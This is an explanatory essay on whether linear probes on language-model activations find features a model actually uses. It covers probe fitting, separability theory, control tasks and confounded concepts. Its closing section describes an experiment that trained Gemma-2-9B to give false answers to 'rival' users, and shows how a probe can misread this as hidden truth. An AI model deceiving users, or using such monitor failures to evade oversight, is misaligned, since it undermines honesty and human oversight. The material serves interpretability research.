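# Do Linear Probes Find Features a Model Actually Uses?

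## What a linear probe is and the argument built on it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to find out what information they carry. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. If a probe can tell from a single layer of a language model whether the sentence the model is processing is true, then something in that layer correlates with truth. Researchers often also conclude that the network represents truth and that its behaviour depends on this representation. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and they also serve as alarms, for instance to flag a model that may be acting deceptively.

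### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output through a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then at every layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. In Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, an activation has 4,096 entries.

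Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ (leaving out a normalisation step) as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + attention output + MLP output

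Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position on its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of the residual stream as a shared channel that the network's components read from and write to. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so information can be in the stream at layer 20 even if nothing after layer 20 depends on it.

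### How researchers make a probe

For example, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studies truth using short statements, some true and some false, written from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2 models on these statements and recorded the residual stream at the punctuation mark that ends each one, using layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They chose that position because swapping activations between a true prompt and a false one had shown that the vectors around the end of the statement affect whether the model goes on to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE".

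Using the labels and activations, the researcher fits a weight vector w and a number b so that the score w·h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on examples that were not used to fit it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), for example, trains on 80% of the statements and tests on the other 20%. A property is decodable if a specified kind of probe can predict it from activations on examples outside the probe's training set. The held-out examples usually come from the same templates as the training examples, so the test can show whether a probe has merely memorised its training examples, but little else.

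The probe answers "true" when the score exceeds a threshold, usually zero. The activations that score exactly zero form the separating hyperplane. If activations had only two entries, the hyperplane would be a line, and one could draw it. Take w = (3, 4) and b = −10:

```
                            C (5, 5)
                          /
A (-2, 4)                /
   \                   /    w = (3, 4)
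     \                /
        \           /
           \       /
             \    /
                B (2, 1)
                   \
                     \   hyperplane: score = 0
```

Points A and B both score zero. The step from B to A is (−4, 3), and w·(−4, 3) = −12 + 12 = 0, so w is perpendicular to the line. The same algebra works in 4,096 dimensions. If two activations both lie on the hyperplane, subtracting their scores gives w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0. A step of the same length in the direction of w leads from B to C, where the score is 25, and no other step of that length raises the score as much. Movement perpendicular to w doesn't change the score, however large it is, so the probe's answer depends only on how far an activation lies along w.

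### Three ways to obtain the weight vector

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and finds the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. When a hyperplane separates the training data perfectly, the direction of w tends towards that of the maximum-margin separator, the hyperplane farthest from the nearest examples on either side. The few examples closest to the boundary then determine the direction.

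Least squares treats the label as a number, say 1 for true and 0 for false, and minimises the summed squares of (w·h + b − label). It suits quantities as well as classes: Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fit it to the birth years of named people, using 8,000 prompts so that the 4,096 weights have a unique solution. A ridge penalty adds λ‖w‖² to the sum, which discourages large weights. Its effect is easiest to see along the principal directions of the data, the perpendicular axes along which activations vary without correlation. For n examples, the weight on each such axis is

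covariance with the label / (variance along the axis + λ/n)

When λ = 0, an axis along which activations barely vary can get a huge weight even if its covariance with the label is tiny. When λ is very large, the variance along each axis stops mattering, and w points almost exactly along the vector of covariances between the activations and the label.

The mean-difference probe requires no fitting. Its w is the average activation of the positive class minus that of the negative class, and the researcher sets the threshold separately, for example halfway between the two averages. With two classes, the covariance of activations with the label is a constant multiple of this vector, so a heavily penalised ridge probe and a mean-difference probe point the same way. Marks and Tegmark, who call the method mass-mean probing, also give a corrected version, w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the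 two averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class averages. This version is the same as linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936.

All of these methods tend to classify well. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, logistic regression and a support vector machine (which maximizes the margin directly) were the most accurate, with the mean difference somewhat behind, while Marks and Tegmark found the mean difference about as accurate as logistic regression. But methods with similar accuracy can still produce different directions, so a researcher who wants to treat w as a fact about the network has to specify which method produced it.

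Accuracy also depends on the threshold. Many studies therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and −0.3, and two false ones score 0.4 and −1.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, even though a threshold of zero classifies only three of the five statements correctly. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 means that every positive example scores below every negative one. Because the AUROC takes every possible threshold into account, it can be high even when the probe performs poorly at the threshold a user would choose.

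### From thermometers to directions

The name comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and compared these "probes" to thermometers, which measure temperature in many places without changing it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the probes' error on unseen images fell almost without interruption, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block of layers. The error fell because the network transformed the information in the image into a form that a linear classifier could use more easily. It could not have added information about the image, since all of that information comes from the pixels.

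*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method in language research to two earlier studies, from 2015, that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. In Alain and Bengio's own experiments, the labels were the categories the network had been trained to output, so they were clearly relevant to its task. Alain and Bengio pointed out that other labels would work too, and described inserting probes as a way to ask whether information about some factor is "present in this part of the model". A probe for part of speech, truth or harmful intent still measures whether the information is present, but that information may not be relevant to the network's own task.

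The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, makes that gap easy to overlook. In the strong version, as Barez and colleagues state it, an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is the direction for a concept and each α is how strongly that concept is present. In the weak version, only some concepts are represented this way. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as concepts that networks arrange along curves or spread over several interacting subspaces. The weak version has decent support, but part of that support is the success of linear probes across many models, so it is somewhat circular to use the hypothesis to explain what a probe has found.

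Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, also distinguish three meanings of "linear representation". It can mean that pairs differing only in the concept (king and queen, man and woman) differ by parallel vectors, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. They prove connections between these meanings under formal assumptions. A trained probe gives a vector for measuring the concept, which generally differs from the vector for changing it. The two coincide only under a special choice of how to measure angles.

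The transformer architecture gives another reason to expect features to be directions. Parts of a transformer pass information on through linear maps, such as the final map from the residual stream to scores for the next token. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that any feature such a map reads out must lie in a fixed subspace, the same in every context. To test this, they trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy on unseen problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some training runs the model learned a regular, circular arrangement of the numbers anyway, and in those runs the probe succeeded. This is decent evidence that linear output stages encourage linear features. But the theorem applies only to features that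 a linear map reads, so it doesn't guarantee that any later layer reads a direction found by a probe.

### The argument in four premises

The steps of the argument from "a probe can separate this concept" to "the model uses it" are easy to find in the literature. In *FastCAV* (2025), a paper on explaining image classifiers, a network counts as having learned a concept if a classifier can use the network's activations to separate images of the concept from random images.

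The same paper, *FastCAV*, then treats the vector perpendicular to the boundary as the concept's direction. It follows Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, who named this vector a "concept activation vector" in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). *α-TCAV* (2026) uses the same definition, with the vector pointing towards the concept's side of the boundary. For language models, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise identifies the perpendicular vector with the "truth direction". Belinkov cites work from 2018 for the view that a linear probe, unlike a more complex one, reveals features the network uses. In Belinkov's judgement, early probing work largely took it for granted that the network uses the features a probe finds.

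Put together, the argument starts from the observation that a probe separates the classes on held-out examples, and it needs four premises:

1. The classes are separable because of what the network learned in training.
2. The property that separates them is the named concept, and not a correlate, meaning another property that goes together with it in the data.
3. The weight vector w lies along the network's own direction for that concept.
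4. Later layers read that direction, so that behaviour depends on the value it carries.

If all four steps hold, the network uses the feature. If one fails, the steps before it still support a weaker claim, which is often useful.

If a truth probe does well on held-out city statements but the network's training is not responsible, the result supports only a claim about the data and the probe, namely that a linear classifier can predict these labels from these activations. If training is responsible but the probe separates statements by a property that only correlates with truth, the result shows that the network learned something that tracks the label on this dataset. For city statements, Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as a candidate, since Beijing and China often appear together in text. Such a probe can still sort more statements of the same kind, but it may not work on other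 kinds.

Suppose next that the property really is truth, but w points away from the network's direction for it. Truth is then linearly decodable from the activations, and w is a working filter, a vector that reads the concept out. It need not be the pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, so editing activations along w or comparing its angle with other vectors could mislead. If w does lie along the network's direction but no later layer reads it, we can say that the network represents truth at this layer. One way this can happen, according to Barez and colleagues, is through "leftover" information from earlier processing. The last premise requires later layers to read the direction, and this kind of reading does occur in real models. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced features that some layers write into small subspaces of the residual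 stream and later layers read out.

Even if a step in the chain fails, the network may still use the concept of truth, either along a direction other than w or in a form that no linear probe captures.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) grade their claims in a similar way in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They probed π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, for the fraction of the task remaining. Their weakest grade requires only a correlated signal on data like the training data. A probe at the earliest layer easily met this requirement, explaining 95% of the variance, but its output hardly changed when the instruction named a different object, so it was probably using the images alone. A probe trained with swapped instructions did respond to them and met the requirement for the next grade, though it explained only 33% of the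 variance on ordinary data.

The test for the highest grade is whether pushing activations along w, the probe's weight vector, changes what the robot does. Bhardwaj and colleagues pushed at the earliest layer, by an amount corresponding to a fifth of the task. Probes at later layers showed no change in progress, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. They conclude that progress is decodable but not steerable. Because they pushed along w, the result is less specific about the four premises than it sounds. It would be the same whether w missed the network's direction for progress or matched a direction that no later layer reads.

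*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports the same problem in a language model. The study breaks a true/false probe into the features of a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The features that align best with the probe's weight vector need not be the ones that drive the model's answers. Features chosen by both their alignment and how they activate flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as features chosen by alignment alone. In this setting, finding what the model uses required changing the activations and observing the answers, because inspecting w was not enough.

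## When classes are separable for reasons unrelated to what the network learned

Activations have thousands of dimensions, and in a space that large a hyperplane can often separate two classes even if the labels are random. So the classes may not be separable because of what the network learned in training, as the first premise assumes.

### Counting the labellings a hyperplane can separate

Suppose we have n points in d dimensions and give each point one of two labels. There are 2ⁿ ways to do this. A theorem that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of these labellings that some hyperplane separates:

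2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from m, and is zero when k is larger than m. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means no three lie on a line, and in d dimensions means no d + 1 lie on one hyperplane. Their arrangement does not otherwise affect the count. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had derived the result a year earlier, and Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the underlying geometry to the nineteenth-century mathematician Schläfli.

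For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, a line can leave all four on one side (2 labellings, since they can share either label), cut off one corner (8), or separate two neighbouring corners from the other two (4). The remaining two labellings give each diagonal its own label. With corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), this is exclusive-or, where the label depends on whether exactly one coordinate is 1. No line can separate the diagonals, because they share a midpoint. A linear score at the midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends of either diagonal, so it would have to be both positive and negative.

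*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, since a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a fixed point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that allow both is the count for the old points in d − 1 dimensions. Three points in a plane have 8 separable labellings and three points on a line have 6, so four points in a plane again have 8 + 6 = 14.

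Llama-2-7B's residual-stream activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a hyperplane can separate any two-class labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position. At 8,194 points, it can separate exactly half of the possible labellings. The separable fraction equals the chance of getting at most 4,096 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, where n is the number of points, so it drops steeply around 8,194, from more than 98% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400. Real activations may not be in perfectly general position, but if a probe perfectly separates the 2,000 labelled activations it was fitted to, that is still no evidence that the network has anything to do with the labels.

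### What held-out tests leave open

Held-out testing deals with this problem. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, a hyperplane that separated the training set would get only about half of the new examples right, and with 1,000 new examples it would very rarely reach 55%. Cover called a new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that fit the training set put it on one side and some on the other. With random labels in 4,096 dimensions, even 8,194 training examples leave nearly every new point ambiguous. So when a probe gets 90% of a large held-out set right, some regularity must connect the activations to the labels.

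The regularity a probe finds may have nothing to do with the network's training. The probe may have learned to compute the label itself from simpler information in the activations. Or the label may be so easy to read from the input text that a probe would succeed on almost any encoding of that text.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can itself learn a task such as part-of-speech tagging. Suppose the activations encoded only each word's identity. A probe with enough weights could still memorise that "the" is a determiner and "dog" is a noun. It would also do well on held-out text, because new sentences mostly reuse familiar words.

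Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this a probe can do. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the 45 real tags, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A network can't have learned these tags in training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers that predates most transformers, they found:

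| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with a large hidden layer is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but it also memorises nearly all the random ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes at the time, didn't reliably help. The linear probe's accuracy is much better evidence, though it also memorised most of the random tags. Linearity limits what a probe can learn by itself, but with 45 classes and a long activation vector, it can still learn a lot.

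Random labels make a useful control only if they follow a rule that also applies to new examples, such as one fixed random label per word. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a study of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, trained a control probe on random labels and found it predicted the model's real answers no better than chance. But any probe trained that way would do no better than chance on new questions, however much it could memorise, so this control adds little to ordinary held-out testing.

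The right rule depends on which shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all the activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control by a margin that position can't explain, averaging 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

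Researchers still use selectivity to measure decodability. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), for example, use it in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* to track 12 concepts over 19 stages of a model's training. But control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) extracted labels by prompting a language model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations, and reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. If a network makes word identity easy to read, any probe will do better on the control task. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, and a low value doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

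### Untrained networks

A more direct test of the first premise is to keep the network's architecture, replace its trained weights with random ones, and train the same kind of probe on the new activations. Any accuracy the probe still achieves can't be due to the network's training.

Random layers often preserve much of their input, and their nonlinear steps can even make a label linearly readable by accident. For example, a linear probe can compute the exclusive-or of two bits, x₁ and x₂, if the activation contains their product x₁x₂ as well as the bits themselves. The score 1 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂ is 1 when the bits are equal and −1 when they differ. A layer with thousands of random nonlinear units gives a probe many such combinations to use.

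*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes an extreme case in a network that builds molecules step by step. Linear probes on the network's activations predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586. The same probes on an untrained copy, given the same 32,054 molecules, scored 0.581. For every property tested, the untrained network's score was within 0.036 of the trained network's. Training clearly mattered, because only the trained network could generate good molecules that chemists can synthesise, but the probes weren't sensitive to what it had changed.

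Results are more mixed for models of brain signals. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), random weights matched or beat pretrained ones for three of six models on sleep staging, three on emotion recognition, and only one on detecting the brain's response to an event. Two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, so a small advantage over a single untrained copy may be due to chance.

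The choice of untrained baseline also matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used probes on the language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It compared the model with 100 copies that had random transformer layers but kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. At the last layer, probes on the randomised copies still explained about 38% of the variance. The trained layers improved on that, but a comparison with random guessing would have attributed to them geographic information that was already in the embeddings. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two cases by calling information "decodable" if a probe can extract it, and "emergent" only if the pretrained network also outperforms a random one of the same design.

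Training may have added something to a representation even when a probe does equally well on an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang also probed ELMo's second layer and an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word embeddings. With a linear probe, part-of-speech accuracy was 96.6% for the trained layer and 96.3% for the untrained one, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. The probe on the untrained layer could rely heavily on word identity. Word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, but accuracy was about the same. Hewitt and Liang take this as evidence that training had produced something beyond word identity, and I see no simpler explanation for these results.

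### Baselines that read only the text

A text-only baseline is a classifier that uses only the words of the input, not the network's activations. Many use TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs in it, with less weight on words that are common across the dataset. If such a classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network learned to distinguish the classes.

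Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, counts a probe as evidence only to the extent that it beats the best of four baselines of this kind. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, 784 factual questions and probed its activations just before the first word of each answer. One probe detected whether a question was about events after the model's training data ended, and was right 98.2% of the time. Text features alone reached 95.2%, because nearly all of these questions name a year, so the probe's accuracy is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A probe for whether the answer would be correct beat the baselines by only 2.4 points, which is within the noise.

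The probe that distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers did better, beating the baseline by 7.4 points, about four times the variation between test splits. Kazei's explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision, so its late layers have to encode it, while correctness is a relation between the answer and the world that the model need not represent. This seems right for Qwen3-1.7B but doesn't hold for every model. On a different set of questions, the correctness margin was 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Margins of a point or two mean little, because the probe's score is the best from 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best from only four classifiers.

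Misleading wording makes the comparison between probes and text baselines more demanding. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to classify what a query requires of a model along three axes. On 220 queries with deceptive surface cues, the probes got all three axes right 60.45% of the time, against 35.91% to 38.64% for three text baselines. Activations can help with sentiment because word counts handle phrases like "not bad" poorly. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), an activation-based method reached an AUROC of 0.97 on sentiment, against 0.83 for TF-IDF. TF-IDF reached 0.904 on toxicity, and word counts are just as important a baseline for probes that flag harmful prompts.

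A baseline should also be tested on the same new data as the probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a TF-IDF classifier on the same synthetic conversations as its probes, then tested both on other datasets, where the classifier did significantly worse. This is good evidence that the probes detected more than vocabulary, though they could still have detected something that only correlates with the label.

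### The objection from information theory

Researchers can always build a stronger text-only baseline. At the extreme, the baseline is another large language model, which could extract almost anything from the text that the first one did. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that, in principle, the text always contains at least as much information as a model's representations of it.

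They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label T and activations R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T | R) is what remains once the activations are known. The network computes R from the sentence S, and processing can't add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If different sentences always produce different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so nothing is lost either and the two sides are equal. The activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same is true of a randomly initialised network, as long as it also keeps different sentences apart.

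Pimentel and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe learned the task. They recommend using the most accurate probe researchers can train, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information present. They also object to penalising memorisation, which they consider part of knowing a language, and point out that the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters.

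The argument is sound, but it concerns the amount of information, while the first premise concerns how easy the information is to extract. Much like a simple probe, each later layer can apply only a limited transformation to the activation it receives, so it may be unable to use information that takes a large separate network to recover. Making information easier to extract is a large part of what training does, as Alain and Bengio saw when their probes' error fell from layer to layer.

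Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reply and urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. In their own experiments, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. The estimates gave BERT more information than fastText in only five languages, and less in Turkish, Tamil and Basque. Less is impossible in theory, because BERT's activations also determine the word, so with limited data the probes were measuring ease of extraction.

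*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one way to measure how easily a probe can extract a property from activations. Suppose two people both have the activations, and one must send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. They train a probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the rest. Without a probe, 1,000 evenly split yes/no labels take 1,000 bits. If the probe learns enough from the first 100 labels to give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on each of the other 900, those 900 take about 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 237 bits. If it needs 800 labels to get that good, the total is about 830 bits. The probe's final accuracy could be the same in both cases, but the property is much easier to extract in the first.

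Untrained networks and text-only classifiers allow a similar but rougher comparison. They can show that training made a label easier to read from the activations, but not that the trained activations contain more information than the input.

### When a linear probe finds nothing

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed linear probe that a network doesn't represent a property. For example, a small text classifier made as an interpretability puzzle detects eight properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions food or a country, each with more than 95% accuracy. On one of its hidden layers, with 64 dimensions, linear probes for seven of the properties had AUROCs above 0.99. The linear probe for "country" had an AUROC of 0.49, about chance, while a small nonlinear probe on the same activations reached 0.99.

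The network had stored two properties along one direction. The side of the centre on which an activation falls indicates whether the text mentions food, and its distance from the centre indicates whether the text mentions a country:

```
no country          country      country           no country
 no food            no food        food               food
---xxxx---------------oooo----|----oooo---------------xxxx---
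                              0
              position along the food direction
```

A linear score can only rise or fall along this line, so it can't be high in the middle and low at both ends. The average activations with and without a country are nearly the same along it, so the mean-difference probe finds nothing there either. Squaring the position fixes this, and the squared value alone predicts "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. Food and country occur independently in the data, so neither is a proxy for the other.

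Researchers can also deliberately train a network to produce such arrangements. In a variant of the puzzle, the network had to detect countries while preventing a linear classifier from reading "country" from part of its activations. The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.52, yet the network still detected countries with about 95% accuracy.

Linear probes can miss information in large models too. In *Reasoning Theater*, a linear probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions with 31.85% accuracy. An attention probe, which learns how to weight and combine activations from many token positions, reached 87.98%. A researcher who tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the activations contained almost no information about the answer.

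A more flexible probe brings back the problem of memorisation, so Barez and colleagues advise caution when a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails. Memorisation is less of a concern for the puzzle network because its nonlinear readout is so simple. Once the food direction is known, squaring a single number recovers the feature, so the probe had very little room to learn the task by itself.

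## When several concepts fit the same labels

A probe can pass every test described so far and still detect the wrong concept. The second premise is that the property separating the classes is the one the researcher named, not a correlate. Suppose two concepts, A and B, agree on every training example, so their labels are identical. Because fitting uses only the activations and the labels, a probe for A and a probe for B will have the same weight vector and the same training accuracy.

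If the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, the concepts fit the same labels there too, so held-out accuracy can't show which concept the probe detects. More data from that source doesn't help, and comparison with an untrained network doesn't either, because the trained network may have learned both concepts.

The problem is milder if A and B agree on only 95% of examples. A probe that reads B perfectly will then score 95% on the labels for A, so only accuracy above 95% is evidence that the probe reads something other than B.

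### Two filled cells out of four

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for truth. The researcher asks a model factual questions, always with the instruction to answer correctly, and collects right and wrong answers. Every true answer in this dataset also follows the instruction, and every false answer breaks it. Truth and instruction-following can combine in four ways, but the training set contains only two of them:

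| Instruction | Answer | In training set? | A truth probe scores it | A compliance probe scores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctly | Paris is in France | Yes | High | High |
| Answer correctly | Paris is in Egypt | Yes | Low | Low |
| Answer incorrectly | Paris is in Egypt | No | Low | High |
| Answer incorrectly | Paris is in France | No | High | Low |

A real probe's score may also depend on both truth and compliance. Let t be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, let c be +1 for a compliant answer and −1 for a noncompliant one, and suppose the score is αt + βc. The training examples score α + β or −(α + β), so probes with the same sum α + β give them identical scores. When the instruction is to answer incorrectly, true answers score α − β and false ones β − α. The AUROC for truth on those examples is 1 if α is larger, 0 if β is larger and 0.5 if they are equal.

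The researcher needs to add both the third and fourth rows. The third row, labelled false, rules out compliance alone. But "true and follows the instruction" still fits the labels, and a linear score can compute it, since t + c − 1 is positive only when both t and c are +1. The fourth row rules this out.

### Which concept a probe tends to pick

When several concepts fit the same labels, the fitting method still returns one vector, usually weighted towards the concept that moves the activations most. Suppose concept A moves them by 3 units along one axis, concept B moves them by 1 unit along a perpendicular axis, and nothing else varies. If A and B always occur together in the training data, the positive examples are at (1.5, 0.5) and the negative ones at (−1.5, −0.5). The mean difference is (3, 1), and the maximum-margin separator has the same direction. A new example with A but not B, at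 (1.5, −0.5), scores 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, close to the 5 for an example with both, so the probe responds mainly to A.

If A and B move the activations by a and b units, that new example scores (a² − b²)/2. An evenly split concept contributes variance equal to a quarter of its squared movement, so each concept counts in proportion to its variance. The covariance-corrected probe also accounts for background variation, so A counts as a² divided by the within-class variance along A's axis.

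Two concepts that a network computes equally well can account for very different shares of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two properties of its input, one easy and one hard, without error on unseen inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

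The underlying experiments come from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024). In the basic version, the easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Pushing activations along either property's direction flipped the matching output and did not change the other, so the network used both properties. Flipping the output for the hard property took a smaller push.

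The same study then tested a setup almost identical to an ambiguous probe. It trained new classifiers on the network's frozen activations, using labels that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well, and tested them on examples where the two disagreed. The classifiers relied on both properties equally when both were weak predictors, but strongly favoured the easy one when both were strong predictors. Properties that a network learns earlier, or that occur more often in its training data, also tend to get more variance. One exception is a set of image experiments in which residual networks gave more variance to shape than to colour, although colour was easier to learn.

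A preference for large margins has a similar effect. Maximising the margin amounts to keeping the weights small, and a concept that moves activations a long way can produce a given score with a small weight. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) analyses a linear task in which one feature fully determines the label and a shortcut adds no information. Standard training still produces a model that depends more on the shortcut than on that feature.

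During its own training, the network may also have come to favour one of several features that fit the same labels. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on labels that each of two features predicted perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Colour was also the easiest of the three for a linear classifier to decode from an untrained network, and texture was the hardest. In some cases, the less favoured feature became harder to decode than it had been before training.

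Hermann and Lampinen also trained a small network on data with an easy feature and a harder, more reliable one. The hard feature, an exclusive-or, matched the label 90% of the time, but the network still favored the easy feature when that feature matched only 80% of the time. So a simple correlate is a more likely candidate than a complex target concept, even when it fits the labels slightly less well.

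### Allies and rivals

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which truth and a competing concept agree in one setting and are opposites in another. The prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and which letter stands for 0 and which for 1 is set separately in each prompt, so a probe can't get the bit from the letter alone.

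Jayabahu trained Google's language model Gemma-2-9B with rewards for playing this way, until it gave rivals the false value on every evaluation trial. The probes read the activation just before the answer and predict the secret bit. This bit always matches the answer the game prescribes on ally trials, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing", and is always its opposite on rival trials. Flipping every label turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so when a probe fitted on ally trials is scored on rival trials, its AUROCs for the secret bit and the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

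At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly in reverse, which it couldn't have done without information about the bit. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. Seen alone, the first probe's score could be mistaken for a sign that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

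The jointly fitted probe was trained to rank both kinds of trial correctly, so it isn't the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed. It also can't be combining the prescribed answer with the user's role, because the true bit is the exclusive-or of those two, which no linear score of them can compute. The activations must therefore contain something else that tracks the bit.

The ally-fitted probe fails on rival trials only in the later layers. In one run, it ranked these trials perfectly at some earlier layers, but its AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27 of 42. A plausible reason is that late layers prepare the output, so the upcoming answer affects the activations more than the bit does, and the probe tracks the answer. Results from two other models fit this explanation. Those models had learned to give rivals the same value regardless of the bit, so their answers could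 not reverse the ranking, and their ally-fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials.

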